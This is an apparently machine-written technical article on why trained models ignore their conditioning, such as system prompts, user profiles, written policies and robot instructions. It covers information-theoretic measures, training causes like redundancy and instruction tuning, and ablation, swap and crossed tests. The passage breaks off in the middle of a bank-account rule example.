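# When trained models ignore the information meant to steer them

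## What it means for a model to ignore its conditioning

Many machine-learning models take two inputs. One is the material to work on, such as a question, a document or a camera image of a table. The other, called the conditioning, specifies how the model should treat that material. It might be an instruction from the company that runs the service, a description of the user, or a rule that the answer has to satisfy. Developers use conditioning because one trained model has to serve many purposes, and writing a paragraph of instructions takes far less work than training a new model for each of them.

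A model ignores its conditioning when it produces much the same output whatever the conditioning contains. For example, a robot asked for the green cup picks up the red one, as it always did in training. Such a model is context-blind, and it can still score very well on ordinary tests. From here on, x is the main input, c is the conditioning and y is the output.

### The kinds of conditioning

The most familiar kind of conditioning is the system prompt, the text a deployed language model receives before the user's first message. A bank might use one to forbid its assistant from giving investment advice. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) gathered 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed, and found that they read more like configuration files than statements of values. By a rough automatic count, 58% of the words dealt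 with tools and protocols and about 5% with safety.

A user profile describes the person asking. If it records that the user is vegetarian, a recipe assistant should not suggest chicken. The profile can be a written note or a list of numbers that another network inferred from the user's past choices.

A written policy is a set of rules in ordinary language, often meant for a guard model, which checks whether prompts or responses break those rules. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a firm must delete personal data within 90 days, and a case in which the firm kept the data for 400 days. The guard model should flag this case, but not if the rule allowed two years.

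A goal is the task an agent or robot has to carry out. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene with several bowls, a stove and a drawer, where the instruction may be to put a bowl in the drawer or on the stove. The controller, the trained function that turns observations and instructions into movements, needs the instruction to determine which task to carry out.

The remaining two kinds of conditioning are not supplied as text alongside x. A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, for instance to make the letters it writes more formal. A constitution is a document of principles that a developer uses in training. One principle might be that the model should tell people plainly when their business plan has a flaw. The document need not be present when the model runs, so saying that a model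 ignores its constitution means that training on a different document would have left its behaviour about the same. That claim takes much more work to check.

### Putting a number on influence

Given a main input x and conditioning c, a model assigns each possible output y a probability p(y|x,c). Averaging this probability over the conditionings that might accompany x gives p(y|x), the best forecast available to someone who can see x but not c. For a context-blind model, p(y|x,c) is nearly equal to p(y|x) for every c.

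Conditional mutual information turns "nearly" into a quantity. It is how much the conditioning tells us about the output when we already know the main input:

I(y;c|x) = H(y|x) − H(y|x,c)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, here in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the output given only x, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given both x and c. The difference between them equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(y|x) to p(y|x,c), a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, averaged over inputs and conditionings. It is zero exactly when the conditioning does not change the output distribution.

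Suppose a model answers "block" or "allow" and is given one of two rules, each equally often. If it always blocks under one rule and always allows under the other, I(y;c|x) is one bit. If it allows 90% of the time under the lenient rule and 80% under the strict one, the value is about 0.014 bits. In the second case, the rules have some effect that many tests could detect, but whoever wrote them would not think they were working.

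Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, applied this measure to question answering. They call the divergence that a single context produces its persuasion score, and the average over contexts the question's susceptibility. For example, if a model reads that Harry hugged Voldemort, its answer about whether they are friends should change little, because its training data is full of their enmity. The same sentence about Susie and Alia, two names with no history, should largely determine the answer. Since summing over every possible text is impossible, they estimated the scores from a sample of 600 contexts for each topic and used the model's next token as a stand-in for its whole answer.

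*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) presents an older measure from machine translation, conditional cross-mutual information, which compares the uncertainty about a reference translation with and without the surrounding text. It measures whether context helps the model predict the right output, whereas susceptibility measures whether context changes the output at all. A model that responds to its conditioning in useless ways would score well on susceptibility and badly on the translation measure.

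Both values depend on which conditionings the tester pairs with which inputs. I(y;c|x) cannot exceed H(c|x), the uncertainty about the conditioning once the main input is known. If each input in the test set appears with only one conditioning, H(c|x) is zero, and a model that follows its conditioning perfectly gets the same score as one that ignores it.

### A strict rule and a lenient rule

A guard model that must block or allow requests according to a rule can easily end up ignoring the rule. Suppose it may be given either of two rules. The strict rule belongs to a homework site for schools and blocks anything to do with stealing passwords. The lenient rule belongs to a closed laboratory of hired security testers and allows all of it. One request, which is harmful, asks for working password-stealing code. The other, which is borderline, asks for a general account of how such code works.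 The right answer depends only on the rule, because the strict rule blocks both requests and the lenient rule allows both.

Suppose a test set of 1,000 items nearly always pairs harmful requests with the strict rule and borderline requests with the lenient one.

| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 475 items, block | 25 items, allow |
| Borderline request | 25 items, block | 475 items, allow |

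A model that ignores the rule, blocks everything harmful and allows everything borderline gets 950 items right, or 95%. If the same number of items is spread evenly, 250 to a cell, the same model gets 500 right, or 50%. A model that applies the rule but gets 6% of items wrong scores 94% on either set, so on the lopsided set it ranks below the model that ignores the rule. The ceiling H(c|x) is about 0.29 bits for the lopsided set and 1 bit for the balanced one.

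The fall to 50% depends on the rule reversing the right answer for both requests. If the lenient rule still blocked the harmful code, the blind model would score 75% on the balanced set, which could be mistaken for the score of a mediocre model that does use the rule. The test also fails to catch a model that reads the rule but ignores the request, since that model scores 100% on both sets. Sadhu and colleagues avoided this problem in their own benchmark by choosing pairs of rules that give opposite verdicts on each of two cases. Two data-retention rules can form such a pair. Data kept for 400 days breaks a rule to delete within 90 days but satisfies a rule to keep records for at least a year, and data kept for 30 days does the reverse. Neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the answer, and a simple word-counting classifier that the researchers trained on their 200 sets of this kind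 did no better than chance.

Real benchmarks can be as lopsided as the first table. Lian and colleagues trained a robot controller with the language instruction hidden, and it still completed 44.6% of attempts across 24 kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for a controller that received the instruction. On a different benchmark, where the same scene could go with several tasks, hiding the instruction cut success from 97.4% to 9.8%. Anyone who looked only at success on the kitchen tasks would have had little reason to suspect that the instruction made almost no difference there. Lopsided pairings in the training data also help to create context-blind models, as the next section explains.

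### An early case

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) encountered a version of this problem in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, when they trained variational autoencoders on sentences. An encoder compresses each sentence into a vector, the latent variable (c in the notation used here), and a decoder reconstructs the sentence from it. A penalty term in the training objective penalizes the encoder for the information the vector carries. The decoder also received the preceding words (x), which were enough to predict the next word about as well as it could. Most training runs ended with the penalty at zero. The encoder gave every sentence the same distribution of random vectors, the decoder ignored them, and the model behaved as an ordinary language model with close to the best achievable likelihood. The team got the decoder to make some use of the latent variable by phasing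 the penalty in slowly and hiding some of the preceding words during training. By 2019 the failure was known as posterior collapse, and *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) attributes it to decoders powerful enough to do without the latent variable.

### Four failures that look alike

From a model's inputs and outputs, a tester can tell that the output did not change as it should have when the conditioning changed, but not why. Several different faults can cause this, and a repair for one may not fix another.

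The conditioning may never reach the model's internal state in usable form. This is posterior collapse again. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports it in a system that infers a user's profile from their choices between pairs of responses. The researchers created an opposite for each user by reversing every choice. In the version built on one language model, the encoder ended up producing the same profile for a user and their opposite, so the later parts of the system had no way to distinguish them.

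In other models the information is present but does not determine the output. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a robot's scene fixed and changed which object the instruction named. Across four controllers, the robot still went to the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials. Yet when they trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) on two of the controllers, the probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence did change the controllers' behavior, reducing success at the original task, in some settings by more than 90%. The conditional mutual information was therefore above zero in these models, even though they usually failed to follow the changed instruction. A low value is good evidence that a model ignores its conditioning, but a positive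 value does not establish that the model follows it.

A model may also ignore its conditioning in favor of a competing instruction. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from around 2024 with one demand in the system prompt, such as writing at least ten sentences, and a contradictory one in the user's message, such as writing fewer than five. The models met a single demand 74.8–90.8% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the demands conflicted, they followed the system prompt, which was supposed to take priority, in only 9.6–45.8% of responses on average. A tester who tried the system prompt only in such conflicts might conclude that the models could not use it at all.

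Finally, a prompt's influence can fade as the text after it grows. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave language models two different prompts followed by identical text and tracked the difference between their internal states. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly as a power of the text's length, with an exponent of about 0.55 to 0.7, so ten times as much text leaves around a quarter of the difference. This happened even though the prompt remained in the models' context throughout. However, people had written the text used in these measurements. In an ordinary exchange, the model's own replies can carry the prompt's influence forward. For example, an instruction to write in French adds French text to the context.

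These faults are less separate than their descriptions suggest. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied robot controllers much like those of Jiang and colleagues and concluded that the encoded instruction does influence behaviour, but that a stronger habit from training outweighs it. When they amplified the encoded instruction inside one controller, without any retraining, success on a set of picking tasks rose from 3.8% to 53.0%. That increase is hard to explain if the encoded instruction has no effect. At least in these controllers, "encoded but unused" therefore looks like another case of competition, in which the instruction competes with a habit instead of another instruction.

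The length of a conversation also affects how a model handles conflicting instructions. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English and later had the user ask for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange came in between, and never when there were eight. It could still find the original instruction, since it answered correctly almost every time when asked directly whether the two instructions conflicted. They also used models' written reasoning to sort failures by whether the model had missed the relevant instruction, resolved the conflict wrongly, or decided correctly and then written something else. The most common failure varied with the model, the task and the length of the conversation. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, but this variation is reason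 enough not to assume why a model ignored an instruction from the fact that it did.

Sometimes a model is right to ignore its conditioning. If a profile records the user's football team and the user asks at what temperature water boils, p(y|x,c) should equal p(y|x), and a model that worked the team into its answer would be defective. The same profile entry becomes relevant when the user asks what to do on Saturday. A good model is selective, responding to context that should matter and ignoring context that should not (a later section covers ignoring irrelevant context). So before calling a model context-blind, a tester has to be able to name two conditionings that call for different outputs on the same input.

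## Why training can favour a context-blind model

Most of the models described here learn by imitating examples. The training procedure gives the model an input, compares its prediction with the correct output, and adjusts the model's weights to make that output more likely. Training therefore teaches a model to use its conditioning only if doing so improves these predictions. If the main input nearly always reveals what the conditioning requires, the improvement is very small, and a model can finish training with a good score without learning to use its conditioning.

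### The most that reading the conditioning can save

Training usually minimises the log loss, −ln p(y), where y is the correct output in the training data and p(y) is the probability the model gave it. In the previous section, y meant the model's own output. The loss is 0.69 nats at a probability of 50% and 0.05 nats at 95%. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

A model that uses only x minimizes its average loss by giving each output a probability equal to its frequency among examples with that x. The minimum is H(y|x). A model that also uses c can lower the average loss to H(y|x,c). Using c can therefore reduce the minimum loss by at most the difference, which is the conditional mutual information I(y;c|x) from the previous section.

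Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that the output tells us as much about the conditioning as the conditioning tells us about the output. This gives a second expression for the same saving:

I(y;c|x) = H(c|x) − H(c|x,y) ≤ H(c|x)

The inequality holds because H(c|x,y), the uncertainty about which conditioning was present, cannot be negative. H(c|x) therefore limits what training can gain from c, just as it limited what a test could measure. If x reveals c, that gain is zero. Lian and colleagues stated this bound for robot instructions. Their example is the kitchen tasks described earlier, where the scene nearly determines the instruction.

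Suppose a company trains the guard model from the earlier example on data as lopsided as the first test set. The rule determines whether the answer is "block" or "allow", and the request alone predicts the rule 95% of the time. Reading the rule lowers the loss by at most −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or about 0.20 nats per example. If each request came with either rule equally often, the limit would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

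Using the context reduces the loss per token even less when responses are long. Training measures a language model's loss on every token (a word or piece of a word), and the model sees the correct earlier tokens while it predicts the next one. After the first few words of a correct answer in French, it can continue in French without using the prompt that asked for French. The bound applies to the total reduction over the whole response, whatever its length. A reduction of 0.20 nats spread over 200 tokens is 0.001 nats per token.

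The bound limits the benefit of reading c but does not imply a penalty for reading it. When H(c|x) is zero, a model that follows its conditioning and a model that ignores it can have exactly the same training loss, so the data do not favour either one. Lian and colleagues conclude that the collapse prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction, which is a stronger claim than the bound supports. Some objectives add a penalty, such as the one that leads to posterior collapse. Without one, the outcome depends on what the model could do before this training began and on which solution is easier to learn.

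### Simple solutions come first

Neural networks tend to settle on the simplest pattern that reduces their loss, which is called simplicity bias. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a network's choice of feature depended on how reliably the feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input. The information in a written rule is often hard to extract. A guard model only has to classify the request to block everything that looks harmful, but to apply the rule it must also parse the rule and compare the request with it.

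*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) expresses this trade-off as an equation. It treats learning as an attempt to describe the training data in as few bits as possible. The total is the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to correct its predictions, and only the second part grows with the number of examples, N. Applied to conditioning, the argument is that using c shortens the total description once N × I(y;c|x) exceeds the extra bits needed to describe a model that uses it. The table uses an invented figure of 10,000 extra bits and assumes, as before, that c selects between two outputs.

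| How often c takes its default value, given x | Most that reading c can save per example | Examples needed to repay 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 nats | 10,000 |
| 95% | 0.20 nats | 35,000 |
| 99% | 0.056 nats | 124,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.008 nats | 877,000 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks trained to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched from one clue to another as the theory predicted. These were small image classifiers, and real training only approximates ideal compression, so the table illustrates the direction of the effect, but developers can't use it to work out how many examples a language model needs.

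Lopsided data can also help a model learn to use context, provided they include some exceptions. A context-blind model that gives the default output 95% probability has a loss of only 0.05 nats on each ordinary example but 3.0 nats on each exception. The exceptions therefore account for three quarters of its average loss, although they are only a twentieth of the data. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that such a minority can overcome simplicity bias in capable models, because once the shortcut fits the ordinary examples, most of what remains to be learned is in the exceptions.

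Even conditioning that is never redundant can take a long time to learn. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained small transformers on pairs of strings. Each main input had K possible answers, and a two-character selector determined which was correct. With K = 20, using the selector can lower the loss by ln 20, or 3.0 nats, about fifteen times the reduction in the lopsided guard-model example. Yet within a few hundred steps the loss settled at ln K, the best a model can do without the selector, and it often stayed there for thousands of steps. On average, shuffling the selectors did not affect the loss for roughly the first half of this plateau. The model then began to respond to them, well before its loss improved much. Finally, the loss fell almost to zero for nearly all inputs at about the same time.

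Raising K increased the benefit of reading the selector but did not shorten the delay. With 10,000 training examples, the loss began to fall after about 1,600 steps whatever K was, and with 20,000 it took about 3,950. Sahasrabudhe attributes the delay to the K possible answers pulling the weights in competing directions that cancel out, which leaves only a weak signal for the model to start using the selector. When 20% of the examples had an answer chosen at random from the K possibilities, the model needed 16 times as much training. These are mostly single runs of a model with about 600,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Still, a developer who stopped training early in the plateau would have a context-blind model, even though using the selector would help it predict the answers in the training data.

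### Instruction tuning can reduce the use of context

Language models first learn to predict large amounts of text (pretraining) and then learn from examples of requests and good responses (instruction tuning). *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that instruction tuning at first made models rely more on the context they were given, as one would expect, but then partly undid the improvement. "Parametric" refers to knowledge stored in the model's weights, or parameters.

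They instruction-tuned three models, Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, drawing on three public datasets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. Every 50 steps they measured context reliance, the share of questions the model answered from the supplied text when that text contradicted what it had memorised. They built three main sets of such conflicts:

- Biographies of 500 real people, in which a program had consistently replaced names and achievements.
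- 400 questions about invented world events, with passages written by ChatGPT. In one, an earthquake destroys Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. The position of the answer in the passage varied.
- Instructions to end a famous saying with the wrong word, for example to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

During tuning on TULU, Llama2-7B's reliance on context rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. On the invented world events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks (mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension) kept improving long after its reliance on context had begun to fall. That reliance often peaked well before the model had seen all the training data once, so the decline was not ordinary overfitting. Telling the model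 to answer only from the supplied text did not prevent it.

The researchers then changed the training data to find the cause. Reliance on context for questions about capitals still declined when they removed the examples that mention countries or their capitals, about 5% of Alpaca. It also declined when they kept only the 30% of examples that included a context, and when they trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word. But reliance hardly fell when they removed the 25% of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the context. This is good evidence that examples with redundant context cause the decline. A smaller dataset alone cannot explain the result, since reliance fell on the context-only version of Alpaca, which was much smaller.

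One explanation is that different examples drive learning at different stages of training. Suppose one training example says that Emmy loved playing the violin and asks which instrument she played, and another does the same for Einstein. The model has no stored information about Emmy, so it can only learn the answer from the text. It may already have memorised the answer for Einstein. Under the log loss, an example changes the weights more when the model gives its correct answer a low probability. Early in training, examples like Emmy's have the highest loss, and reducing it makes the model attend more to the context. Once the model has learned to do this, their loss is small. Examples like Einstein's then contribute relatively more, and the model can reduce their remaining loss by shifting attention from the context to the name "Einstein", which brings up the memorised answer.

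Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions, with attention to the context rising at the first training step and falling at the second. In Llama2-7B, average attention to the context also rose and then fell, although they do not claim that this caused the change in answers. The proof also accounts for the decline, which the information bound alone cannot explain. In these examples the context always gives the right answer, so a model that always used it would answer correctly. The bound can explain why training does not preserve the use of context, but that use declines only if training also strengthens a competing source of answers.

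Several repairs follow from this argument, but each had a drawback. Adding examples with contradictory facts, equal to 10% of Alpaca, improved results on the altered biographies, which resemble those examples. It did not improve them on the altered sayings, and accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Updating only the weights that determine where the model attends helped on the invented world events but not on the other two sets, and it could lower benchmark scores.

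### Training can attach the habit to a chat template

A chat model receives its input in a template whose markers show which text came from the user and which from the assistant. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* that these markers could reduce a model's use of the user's text. They hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant document, asked about it, and compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models. Most did worse after tuning, but much of the loss disappeared when they removed the template from the tuned models' input. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, reproduced 92.1% of the expected keywords with the template and 95.8% without it.

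Nothing in this test contradicts a memorised fact, so the weakness is not limited to the conflicts that Goyal and colleagues studied. The tuned models could still retrieve the sentence, since their recall recovered when the template was removed. Wang and colleagues examined an attention head that was particularly good at finding information in the context. When the template was present, the head gave less attention to the user's text and more to the assistant's. Manually increasing attention to the user's text raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's recall to 93.8%, which recovered less than half of the loss, so attention explains at most part of it. The same adjustment slightly reduced accuracy on questions that required arithmetic with facts from the passage.

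They traced the habit to training conversations whose responses depended little on the user's text. To estimate how common these conversations were, they measured how much attention a small reference model gave to that text while it processed each response. With a threshold of 60%, only 10% of the turns in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM counted as context-dependent. These shares depend on the threshold and the reference model.

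To fix this, the researchers added a special token to the context-dependent requests during training, and then to every request during testing. Accuracy on SQuAD rose by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and dataset. A Llama-2-7B model trained on ShareGPT made the largest gain, from 34% to 70% on the hidden-sentence test. That model's score for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, so the token may also have triggered other habits the model learned from the marked examples.

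Removing the template during testing can hide the fault, so testers should test a model in the exact format it will receive in use.

### Training with context can have the opposite effect

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, tested the effect of including context in the training data. They trained two versions each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 29,000 examples, with relevant documents included for one version and left out for the other. When the researchers supplied documents at test time, the versions trained with context scored 3.8 to 6.3 points higher on average across 11 datasets. On questions whose documents contradicted common knowledge, they scored 11.6 to 21 points higher.

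The two kinds of model also processed the documents differently. The models trained with context attended most strongly to the document for 60.6% of the tokens in their answers, compared with 23.6% for the models trained without it. Adding a document also changed the internal states of the Llama 3.1 model trained without context less than those of its context-trained counterpart. The average similarity between the states with and without a document was 0.83 for the first model and 0.55 for the second, where 1 means identical.

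Lee and colleagues compared two finished models, whereas Goyal and colleagues followed one model through training, so their results do not conflict. A model trained with context can end up relying on it more than a model trained without context does, but less than it did halfway through its own training.

The extra reliance on context made the context-trained models worse at answering questions that required stored knowledge when no documents were supplied. For a single model, mixing the two kinds of example about equally gave the best balance. Using two separate models worked better, with each request sent to one or the other depending on whether it came with a document. Routing requests this way would not help with a system prompt that accompanies every request.

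Models can also rely too much on context. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or eight were about the subject. Training with a larger number of relevant documents made the models more accurate when the test documents supported the right answer, but less accurate when there were no test documents and easier to mislead with documents that supported a wrong answer.

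Here redundancy weakened the models' use of stored knowledge instead of their use of context. When memory and context both supply the answer, neither adds much to the other, so redundancy can weaken the use of either. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks came to depend on context when it offered a simpler solution. A preference for the simpler solution may also explain why Goyal and colleagues saw the reverse. Pretraining had already stored many of the facts in their examples, so recalling them took little further learning.

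### Evidence from newer models

Goyal and colleagues found the inversion in models from 2023, and not all studies from 2026 repeat their result. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, tracked Llama-3.2-1B through instruction tuning and included conflict questions from Goyal and colleagues in their tests. The model's accuracy on these questions stayed between about 80% and 90%, with no clear rise and fall. However, it came to rely more on contexts that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. A test that uses only simple, well-written contexts could miss that change.

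*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three newer small models. The prompts contained false statements, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, either as a single sentence or as a longer passage with supporting details. The table gives the share of prompts on which the models followed the false statement.

| Model | One sentence: pretrained | One sentence: tuned | Passage: pretrained | Passage: tuned |
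|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models could still follow the context, and usually did when a passage gave more detail, so it is doubtful that the single-sentence results show a severe loss of context use. Rejecting an unsupported falsehood may be reasonable. In any test that uses false facts, including those of Goyal and colleagues, a low score can mean either that the model ignored the text or that it used the text and rejected the claim. A system prompt that asks for short answers is neither true nor false, so a model's tendency to reject false claims may be weak evidence of whether it will obey such a prompt.

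Mostly the same attention heads determined the choice before and after tuning. The ten most influential heads in each version overlapped by 67% to 82%. As with the chat template, tuning seems to have changed how strongly the models use an existing ability, without removing it.

Larger commercial models accepted even unsupported claims almost every time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a single sentence that contradicted the usual answer to a factual question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the contradiction, the figure fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5, and the models were less likely to accept contradictions about well-known subjects. Telling the models to use their own knowledge reduced the figure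 to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. These results rule out a general inability to use context. They do not show whether context use peaked earlier in training and then fell, because the study tested only finished models.

Instruction tuning also does not always make retrieval from context worse. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares the published stages of OLMo-2-7B on a test of recalling information from the prompt. Failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 after instruction tuning and changed little in later stages. Together, the newer studies give reason to check for the inversion in a particular model and dataset, but not to assume that it will occur.

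### When the incentive is present but learning is weak

Redundancy explains why training may give a model little reason to use context, but not why a model that has a reason sometimes still fails to learn to use it. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways and measured how often it followed a text that contradicted a fact it knew. Five of the nine used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers to each question and training favours the ones that score best.

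Four of the five rewarded performance on ordinary questions. In the basic version, the model's score on those questions rose from 0.44 to 0.56, but it followed contradictory texts only 0.6 percentage points more often, on average over four runs. Redundancy could explain this, since a model can improve at ordinary questions without learning to prefer the text to its memory when they disagree.

This explanation accounts less easily for the fifth version, which trained on contradictory texts and rewarded the model for giving the answer in the text. The rate rose by just 0.8 points in a single run, possibly because the model seldom gave that answer and so training had few correct attempts to reward. To test this idea, Gupta and Gupta first used supervised examples to make such answers more common, then repeated a GRPO recipe. The second stage added 0.1 points.

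Other methods worked better from the same starting point. Supervised training on mostly contradictory texts left the rate 4.4 points higher than training on a matched set without them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised it by 9.2 points, and on questions like those in its own training data the rate rose from 59% to 96%. The methods also differed in data and amount of training, so these results don't isolate the effect of the algorithm. They do show that even when the conditioning is informative and the reward depends on it, a model may learn very little from one training recipe and a great deal from another.

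Training can also make a model use context less while the information remains available inside it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's accuracy at recalling information in the prompt fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The accuracy of a probe for that information showed no clear change over the same period. This is one training run, and stable probe accuracy does not prove that the encoded information stayed the same. But if the information was still there, a fix that only made the prompt easier to encode would probably not have helped.

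## How to test whether a model uses its conditioning

A model can get the same score on an ordinary benchmark whether or not it uses its conditioning, so a tester has to change the conditioning and compare the outputs. The simplest way is to remove it (an ablation test). Replacing it with conditioning that calls for a different output (a swap test) gives better evidence. Combining several conditionings with several inputs (a crossed test) gives better evidence still, but takes more work.

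### Deciding what should change

Before running the model, the tester should list some changes to the conditioning and how each should affect the output. For example, removing a ban on investment advice from the system prompt of a bank's assistant should change its reply to "Should I buy shares in my employer?" from a refusal to an answer. Rewording the ban should change nothing. Without such a list, the tester might count any difference in output as success. The robot controllers in the first section behaved differently when they received a random sentence, yet they usually failed to follow a changed instruction.

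Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, listed changes that should and should not affect the advice models give about heart disease. Changing the patient's name should not affect the advice, but changing the cholesterol level enough to move the patient into another risk group should. They measured how often each type of change had an effect, because a model that reacts to everything will do well on the second type and badly on the first. They changed the main input, but the same approach works for conditioning.

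If the conditioning is a set of rules, a program can sometimes work out the right answers. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three models to record facts about images, such as whether an image showed a weapon or a medical setting, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A program then applied written policies to these facts. When the right answer for an image differed between two policies, the researchers knew which clause was responsible.

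### The ablation test

If a model does much worse without its conditioning, something about the conditioning mattered, but not necessarily its content. Removing the conditioning also shortens the prompt, and may leave it in a format the model never saw in training or without an explanation of the task.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, removed the entire list of rules from three models acting as guards. The models began to call almost everything safe, so their F1 scores, which combine the share of violations found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell below 6%. But when the researchers removed only the rule that a request broke, one of the three, DynaGuard-8B, changed its verdict to "safe" just 36% of the time. Its verdicts depended much more on having a list of rules than on which rules were in it, so the drop in F1 doesn't by itself show that it had been applying each rule.

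If performance doesn't drop when the conditioning is removed, the result is also ambiguous if the input reveals the same information. The model might read the conditioning when it is present and infer it from the input when it is absent.

Training a second model without the conditioning, as Lian and colleagues did with their robot controller, measures how much the training data and the benchmark require the conditioning. It doesn't show whether the original model uses the conditioning, because a model may use information it could have managed without.

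### The swap test

A swap test keeps the input the same and replaces the conditioning with different conditioning of the same format and roughly the same length. This avoids most of the problems with ablation. The test measures the flip rate, which is the share of swapped cases in which the output changes as the new conditioning requires.

A pair of test cases should count as correct only if the model gets both answers right. Song and colleagues scored their benchmark this way, using pairs in which one policy blocked an image and another allowed it. On one half of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 score of 65.9% but got only 2.0% of pairs right. A model that blocked every image would get no pairs right, but if half the images were violations, its F1 score would be 67%, because it would find every violation and be correct half the times it blocked an image.

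*Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) confirms this arithmetic with pairs of images that had opposite correct answers to the same question. When the researchers replaced the images with plain grey ones, the five models that kept to the answer format scored exactly 50%, and none got both answers right for any pair.

Suppose a model makes the correct change in 72 of 200 swapped pairs, a flip rate of 36%. The standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 36% ± 1.96 × 3.4 points, or about 29% to 43%. Sadhu and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. Here it gives 30% to 43%.

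This calculation assumes that the 200 pairs are independent. If they came from 50 inputs with four swaps each, and the model always treated the four swaps of an input alike, there would effectively be only 50 observations, and the interval would widen to about 23% to 49%.

The rate of correct flips also depends on the denominator. If the model was right about only 160 of the 200 cases before the swap, 72 correct flips are 36% of all cases but 45% of the cases where a correct flip was possible. Both figures are useful, but a comparison between models needs to use the same one throughout.

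A context-blind model can produce some correct flips by chance if its answers vary from run to run. If it blocks a request with probability p under either rule, it will block under the strict rule and allow under the lenient one with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. It will do the reverse equally often. The 36% in the example is too high to be chance, since the whole interval is above 25%. A flip rate of 20% could be chance, unless reversed flips were much rarer.

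### The crossed test

If a swap test pairs a prohibitive rule with a permissive one, a model can pass by responding only to how permissive each rule sounds. The strict and lenient rules in the first section have the same weakness.

Sadhu and colleagues first built a swap test with 208 cases, each with one prohibitive and one permissive rule. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B to recognise violations, and these reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen compliant case, so guessing gives 0.5.) The same kinds of classifier trained on a crossed test reached only 0.50 and 0.51. The two tests used different cases, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the first classifiers had mostly learned to tell permissive rules from prohibitive ones.

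One set from the crossed test concerns when a bank may carry out only simplified checks on dormant accounts. Rule A allows this for retail accounts below $1,000 and institutional accounts below $5,000. Rule B swaps the two limits. The cases are a retail account and an institutional account, each holding $2,500.

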